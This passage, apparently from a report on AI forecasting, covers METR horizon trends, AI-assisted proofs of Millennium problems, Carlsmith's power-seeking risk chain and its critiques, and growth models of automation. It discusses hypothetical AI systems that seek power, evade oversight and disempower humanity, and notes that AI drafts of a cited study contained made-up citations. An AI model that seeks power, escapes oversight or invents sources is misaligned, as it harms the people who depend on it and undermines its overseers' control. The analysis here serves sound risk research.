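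METR's researchers found in early 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes. If that trend continued, the horizon after t months would be 50 × 2^(t/7) minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 about nine months after the model that set the 50-minute mark, so the formula gives a horizon of about two hours. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 estimate was nearly five hours. For those two models alone, the implied doubling time is a little under four months.

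This is one measurement, and METR's estimates are imprecise for long tasks because it has few of them. Still, extrapolating the trend correctly predicted the direction and rough size of the change, which is better than the tournament's participants managed on benchmarks. But an error in the slope grows quickly. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months for three years gives about 177 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Doubling every four months gives 2,560 hours, more than a year's work. A badly estimated drift causes the same problem in Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel to forecast METR's measure too, which will allow a direct comparison between judgement and the trend.

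Anyone extrapolating a trend also has to choose a quantity that matters. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to measure technological progress. He later extended his law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. METR's measure is much closer to its subject than coal was, but a longer horizon on software tasks with clear success criteria doesn't translate directly into economic effects.

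### Mathematics in 2026

The hardest test so far came from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the pseudonymous writer djbinder reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. Few of the solutions were lucky counterexamples. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined 372 results that OpenAI released in October and found that only 21% were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

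Two of the solved problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes both. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and on 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger one. The same day, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

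The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 277 experts in advance, between 18 August and 15 September 2025, how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median estimate was 20% by 2030, as Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's report on that survey wave (2025). The estimates for 2040 varied widely, and Wladawsky-Berger gives 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter.

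An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so the solution alone is weak evidence against the panel's forecast. The timing is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's solution arrived almost exactly a year after the panel answered. If the 20% is spread evenly over the five years or so to the end of 2030, the first year gets about 4%, and less if the experts expected progress to speed up.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were further out. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus's forecast was in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and was 2035 just before the proof. He warns that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so these dates exaggerate the error. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond current AI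 and suggested "maybe 2050".

| Forecast | When made | Probability or date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | 20% | September 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | October 2026 | "maybe 2050" (Tao) | November 2026 |
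| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 |

A base rate would have done no better. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, a problem that has gone unsolved for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. At the start of 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved for 166 years, so its chance was 1/168, or about 0.6%, for the year and about 0.07% for a period of 40 days. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within roughly that period, and Claude answered 0.05%. The formula was applied correctly, but by 2026 those 166 years were the wrong reference class because only people had been trying to solve the problem.

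Some people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. One successful bet is weak evidence about Schwartz's method, and judging forecasters on the Riemann hypothesis after it has been proved favours whoever was boldest. *Forecaster's Dilemma* warns about this selection error. The test should also include the problems that AI failed to solve. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 (9%), including partial solutions. A forecaster who had predicted that most open problems would be solved by October would also have been wrong.

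P versus NP is the most famous open question in computer science. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on one prediction market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. He thinks 5% was too low and the rise was an overreaction.

### Why good short-term scores may not carry over

Even if forecasters learned to predict benchmarks and theorems well, their forecasts of transformative AI would still need separate support. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't help us choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A larger batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

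AI forecasters face the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Policy depends on such questions because a government wants to know what will happen if it acts.

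Sarma and colleagues give the fullest account of why AGI forecasts are hard to validate. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers found made-up citations and overstated claims in the drafts, and every coauthor then checked every reference. Readers can check the study's main points against the original sources, since it summarises other people's research. But the researchers also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which include the companies behind the three models.

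Today's AGI forecasts are still unresolved, so only older predictions can be checked, and their record is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predicted dates for advanced AI, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. When researchers introduced MMLU in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s, so the test is little use for comparing them. A forecaster who correctly predicted that rise showed skill, but on a measure that can no longer track much progress. High scores can also overstate a model's ability. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that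 it may have seen some of the test in training.

Whether a forecast was right also depends on how its question is worded. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts only an AI system that operates independently and has its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof, so the proof would satisfy the expert panel's wording, which includes substantial help, but probably not the Metaculus wording. AGI is harder to define because it combines many abilities that improve at different rates. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or a long way off, depending on the other 20%.

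Even a perfect forecast of AI's progress in mathematics would leave open the largest question, which is whether that progress extends to other tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The value of the new mathematics is also uncertain. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in under a year, but that AI's effect on mathematical discovery is hard to benchmark.

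### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a technology forecast can affect what it predicts. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry later used "Moore's law" as the baseline for its joint plans, and companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. The forecast was accurate partly because companies worked to meet it, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

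AI forecasts can also affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Fisher and Severini describe how believing that AI will transform the world gives people a reason to race to build it first.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI accident has a 20% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that reduce the chance by half a point. If the forecast is p, the chance becomes 0.20 − 0.5p. A forecaster who announces 20% brings the chance down to 10%, and will seem to have exaggerated the risk. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance is p = 0.20/1.5, or about 13%.

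A self-fulfilling forecast may have more than one right answer. If companies invest heavily only when a breakthrough looks more likely than not, and that investment raises its chance from 20% to 80%, then a published forecast of 20% would be correct, and so would one of 80%. Scoring can't show which one a forecaster should have published, since both would be calibrated. Ordinary probability theory can represent this, but only in a model that includes people's response to the forecast, which extending a trend does not.

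### Bad methods or bad inputs?

Most of the errors seem to come from bad inputs. The tournament's forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released. METR's trend had the right shape but too gentle a slope. The forecast from Laplace's rule estimated machines' chance of success from people's past failures. In each case a forecaster could have kept the formula and changed the inputs, though the right change was much harder to identify beforehand than it looks now.

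A single big revision after a surprise is fine, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests a deeper fault in how people forecast, which is that they react too little each time. Today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, so if forecasters expect next year's probability to be higher on average, they already have a reason to raise today's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a December 2024 post that Mowshowitz quotes. He told readers to imagine how they would feel on hearing that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already, since the news was coming.

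Most revisions have moved the forecast dates closer. The researchers' median moved 13 years closer, Metaculus forecasts of AGI went from about fifty years away to about five, and the site's date for the Riemann hypothesis was still moving closer when the proof appeared. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but these methods are not very independent. The people behind them saw the same new models and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Because the surprises were shared and concerned one technology, they are weaker evidence of a persistent forecasting bias than the same number of separate surprises would be.

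Underreaction would be a failure to follow the mathematics of probability, so it gives no reason to replace that mathematics. Forecasters also cannot fix it by moving every date closer. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

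## What happens when a risk is estimated as a chain of steps?

Nobody can extend a trend line to human extinction. Many forecasters instead split the question into steps that would all have to happen, estimate each step and multiply. For three events the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The multiplication rule holds for any three events, related or not, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Decision analysts use it because people often find a narrow question easier to judge than a broad one, and because two people who disagree about the total can see which step they disagree about.

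### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems beyond human control will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers systems that make and carry out plans, model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

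| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
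| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the six figures in the report. Small increases in the first five, from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would have doubled the result. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

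Splitting a risk into steps does help to locate disagreements. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that in 2023 a group of superforecasters gave his six premises probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They were more worried than he was about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three.

### Steps that move together

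Suppose a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.5. If the two probabilities are unrelated, their expected product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are always both low or both high, it is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9)/2 = 0.41.

The multiplication rule also gives 0.41 if the forecaster applies it properly. Once the first step has happened, there is a 90% chance that both probabilities are the high ones, so the second step's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of both steps is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. A forecaster who gets 0.25 has multiplied 0.5 by 0.5, without updating the second probability to reflect that the first step happened.

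The error grows with the length of the chain. Six such steps give a combined probability of 1.6% if their probabilities are unrelated and 26.6% if they move together. AI risk could easily have this structure, since the difficulty of controlling what a system aims for might affect both whether companies deploy dangerous systems and whether anyone can stop them. But a link between steps can also lower the result. If one of two steps has a probability of 0.1 exactly when the other has 0.9, the product is always 0.09.

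Grossi finds a link between the last two of the four safeguards in the model that gave a 6.25% chance of doom. These are alignment, meaning that powerful AI doesn't have goals that lead it to destroy humanity, and oversight, meaning that people can detect and disable AI that does have such goals. Grossi supposes that half the ways oversight could work rely on aligned AI to do the monitoring. Those ways won't work if alignment has failed, so he raises the chance that oversight fails from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance of doom to 9.4%.

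The philosophers who built the model had already defined each figure as conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. If they took the failure of alignment into account when they chose 50% for oversight, Grossi's correction counts that failure twice. The correction is needed only if they included the condition in the formula but forgot it when choosing the number, which is an easy mistake to make.

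He has a better objection to steps with only two outcomes. If humanity tried to ban research into powerful AI and failed, the attempt might have deprived oversight research of money, leaving people worse prepared than if they had never tried. A step that records only whether a ban succeeded treats a failed ban and no ban as the same. An analyst can add a branch for the failed attempt, though it will need its own probability.

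### The multiple stage fallacy

The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win his party's presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes 1.6% overall. Yudkowsky used this as his main example of what he called *The multiple stage fallacy*. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky conceded that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable, but objected that Silver had probably pictured the later stages without imagining how strong a candidate who passed the early ones would look. Kaufman (2016) discusses this objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

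People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the idea, the market price implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. The article suggests that 90% might have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 80% can't give a ten-step chain more than 10.7%, even if every step is certain.

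Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole chain was 1%. That looks like the fallacy, though medians can produce such a gap even when each person's estimates are consistent. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 90%, a second gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

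Estimating the risk without splitting it into steps also has a problem. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong.

### Routes outside the chain

Even perfect estimates of the six premises would give only the probability of reaching catastrophe by that route. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound. Someone might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition is about right if catastrophe has a 1% or 2% chance in the 95% of futures where at least one premise is false.

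Soares thinks this is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave the premises of the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was probably too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Carlsmith's model requires all six of its conditions to hold for a catastrophe, while any one of several conditions would be enough in Soares's own model.

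*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe rather than whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state might also take many steps. A timid forecaster who gives every step 50% will assign a 1.6% chance to whichever outcome is modeled as requiring six steps, whether that is doom or survival.

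Listing many routes to disaster has its own bias, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. A forecaster who overestimates each at 5% gets 40%. Neither a chain of steps nor a list of routes is neutral, so an analyst who uses only one should at least try the other.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

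Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that forecasters overestimate the risk because they multiply single numbers instead of distributions. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions covered six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, on the assumption that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%, and the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the simulated risks were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%.

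The results are low because multiplying by a probability can lower the product but never raise it. If four steps are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it there. So a wide spread of answers produces many very low products and a few high ones.

Bates borrowed the method from research on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations if there should be many. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The analogy fails for AI risk because the quantity that Bates averages is itself a probability. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 1% or 50%, the chance of catastrophe would be the arithmetic mean, 25.5%.

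Bates converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 50%, this gives 9.1%. An insurer with 1,000 houses, half with a 1% chance of fire and half with a 50% chance, should expect 255 fires and would go bankrupt if it charged for only 91. Bates's own results rule out 1.6% as a betting probability, because about 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean.

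The arithmetic mean of the simulations is about 9.7%, still well below 18.7%. The gap arises because Bates also used geometric means of odds to average the answers for each step, which gives a higher figure than the arithmetic mean when most answers are high. Uncertainty doesn't explain the gap, because when draws are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Replacing a number with a distribution that has the same mean therefore leaves the mean of the product unchanged. There is a reasonable case for using geometric means to combine several people's opinions about one event, but they don't give the probability of an event whose risk is uncertain.

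Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between their answers to different steps. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned system would be hard to stop, and Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlations.

The distribution is useful if someone can find out more before acting. Suppose rewiring one of the insurer's houses costs $10,000 and prevents a $100,000 fire. If the insurer can't tell the houses apart, it should rewire them all. If a free inspection would identify the dangerous half, it could rewire only those and accept a 1% risk on the others, for an average cost of $5,500 a house. Bates similarly recommends doing more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low and having a separate strategy for each case, and this advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%.

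### When the model itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event X itself, they add a second term:

P(X) = P(X given the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a model puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.99 in a million plus 1% of the chance of catastrophe if the model is flawed.

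| Chance of catastrophe if the model is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | about 11 in a million |
| 1% | about 101 in a million |
| 10% | about 1,001 in a million |

In the last three rows, over 90% of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so looking for mistakes in it would be more useful than refining its inputs. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist estimated a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce a disastrous black hole. The chance of an error in the reasoning is vastly larger than that.

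A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately and that the calculations are correct. If each chance is 99%, the chance of at least one failure is about 3%. If a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion and each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.01%.

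Allowing for model error changes an estimate like Carlsmith's 5% much less than it changes a tiny one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his model is bad. If the true risk would then be 20%, the total would be 6.5%, and if it would be 0.5%, the total would be about 4.6%. His own doubts suggest a lower risk, since he worries that his argument describes "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Allowing for model error nearly always raises a tiny estimate because almost any alternative is higher, and for the same reason it lowers an estimate close to 100%.

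### Repairs or signs of failure?

All these corrections apply ordinary probability theory. They require forecasters to change their assumptions about AI or calculate more carefully, but the multiplication rule still holds.

The model-error formula comes closest to a real difficulty, because it requires an estimate of how likely catastrophe is if the model is wrong in a way nobody has identified. Grossi's objection to giving a number to unknown safeguards applies here too. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully account for its own flaws, since that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed.

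The formula still puts bounds on the overall risk. The unknown probability must lie between 0 and 1, so in the one-in-a-million example the overall risk is between 0.99 in a million and just over 1%, provided the 1% chance of a flaw is right. That range is enough for a regulator who would act only on a risk above 2%, but one who would act at 0.1% has to estimate the unknown probability or find a way to decide without it.

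## Can ordinary growth economics represent machines that do most human work?

Economists who study transformative AI usually start from a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to its inputs. The standard inputs are labour (human work) and capital (machines, buildings and other things made for use in production). Forecasts based on such equations range from less than 1% of extra output over a decade to growth of more than 30% a year. Much of that gap comes from differing assumptions about how far machines can replace people.

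### One equation, two futures

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms increase their ratio of machines to workers by 2%. Economists call inputs "gross substitutes" if the elasticity is above 1 and "gross complements" if it is below 1.

Suppose an economy produces output Y from machine work M and human work H, which are equally important. If the elasticity is σ, the usual equation is:

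Y = (½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

M and H both start at 1, so Y does too. M then grows without limit while H stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the equation simplifies to Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H). As M grows, 1/M shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so no amount of machine work can more than double output. With an elasticity of 2, the equation becomes Y = (½√M + ½√H)², and output grows without limit as M does.

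| Machine work | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

The two futures are hard to tell apart from the first year's figures alone. If machine work grows by 40% a year, output grows by 17% in the first year with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 19% with an elasticity of 2. In the eleventh year, output grows by 1% in the first case and 33% in the second.

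### Machines that build machines

Growth can stay fast only if machine work keeps multiplying, and Trammell and Korinek explain how it could in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026). In their simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for workers and output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. A is in effect the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5, owners reinvest 70% of what the machines produce, and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year without any new inventions. If A also rises, growth keeps speeding up.

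This doesn't happen today because, on the evidence Trammell and Korinek cite, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than 1, so there are soon too few people to work with extra machines. If AI raised the elasticity above 1, the long-standing steady growth of rich economies would end, and workers' share of income, which has long been roughly constant, would fall towards zero.

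Trammell and Korinek use a model to answer the common objection that land, energy or minerals would stop the growth. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between natural resources and everything else. Long-run growth then equals productivity growth divided by the income share of the inputs that can't be increased. Today those inputs include labour and receive about two-thirds of income, so productivity growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. If machines could replace labour, only natural resources would be fixed, and if resources received 5% of income, the same productivity growth would give output growth of 20%.

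An elasticity of substitution below 1 between resources and everything else would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far off, partly because sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30% a year. They assume that AI can fully replace a human worker and that technology stops improving. Growth then passes that threshold if the hardware for one artificial worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that price, a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western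 country, is enough. At $50,000, the required rate would be about 46%.

The brain estimate is the kind of assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor found too weak to support a forecast of AGI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn that regulation could prevent it, and that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

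### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so small

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a far lower figure with a method that doesn't require an elasticity. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) from small changes equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. He estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably in that time. Those two figures imply an average cost saving of about 13% on the affected tasks.

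The elasticity doesn't appear in the estimate because it hardly matters when changes are small. In the two-input economy, a 1% increase in machine work raises output by about 0.5% whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore low because he assumes AI will affect few tasks and save a modest amount on each, not because of any bottleneck.

*AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers: the share of tasks that AI can do, the fraction of those worth giving to it, labour's share of costs, and the productivity gain per task. Doubling all four would raise the answer sixteenfold, much as small increases in the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises doubled his estimate. Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, whereas Acemoglu calculated less than 0.1.

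Korinek, in the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?*, calls Acemoglu's estimate a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024. That seems fair, but it means the estimate has little bearing on machines that do most human work. Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for changes that large, because the shares it uses would shift. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the estimate also excludes the most important channels, including AI's effect on research. Adding research requires changing the model, because no choice of the four numbers can represent it.

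### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides the economy into tasks. Within any task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is only 0.3, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones, which the paper calls "weak links", limit total output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

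| Tasks that machines do at no cost | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of the economy) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| Everything but the last 5% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The bottom row shows how much depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

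The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the capital-labour figure also includes firms' ability to give more tasks to machines when wages are high. Computers have become far more powerful since 2000, yet their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as the theory predicts for an elasticity below 1. But all this evidence comes from machines that could do only some tasks. We can use it to estimate how much the remaining bottlenecks hold back an economy, but not to predict how many bottlenecks AI will leave.

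Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, and label the results preliminary. In one version, machines improve relative to people at the pace seen across American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The elasticity is 0.3 in both versions, so weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it.

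Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% by 2040 for the fastest scenario and argues for at least 30%, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real inventors would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The essay also suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment. Machines in the model already replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough, so this addition would matter most if digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't.

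AI could be dangerous even if growth were slow. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers forward. An economy needs all its essential links working to gain much from AI, but someone using AI to break into the financial system would need to damage only one.

### What happens to wages

If some essential work always needs people, wages should rise as everything else becomes abundant. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. It separates "bottleneck" work, which growth can't continue without, from "supplementary" work. In this model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power expands, and people may be left with some of the supplementary work. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated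 because it isn't important enough to spend computing power on.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. If that computing power could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere, the worker earns about $20,000, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because output keeps growing with computing power. Restrepo agrees with Jones and Tonetti that bottlenecks matter, but they differ over whether people will do the bottleneck work.

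Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly, because human work that complements machines even slightly gains from a vast supply of them. If machines are perfect substitutes, adding more of them leaves wages roughly unchanged. Wages can fall if owners take equipment away from human workers to build robots. A carpenter whose employer sells the workshop to pay for an automated factory becomes less productive, even though the economy's output rises.

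### Three scenarios from one model

Korinek and Jones, who come from different sides of the argument about explosive growth, have since worked on a model together. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, fixes the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 and varies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps. Depending on the scenario, American GDP (gross domestic product, the total value of goods and services produced) in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows at 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

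So an elasticity below 1 is compatible with very fast growth for a few years, as the first year of the two-input example suggested. But Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, and their model leaves out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation. They acknowledge that these omissions prevent it from producing explosive growth driven by research, whatever parameter values are used.

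They compare their extreme scenario with the results of more aggressive models, including GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type used in climate economics that links smaller models that affect one another. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's work among the models in which automating both production and research could cause explosive growth.

| Model | What it assumes | Result |
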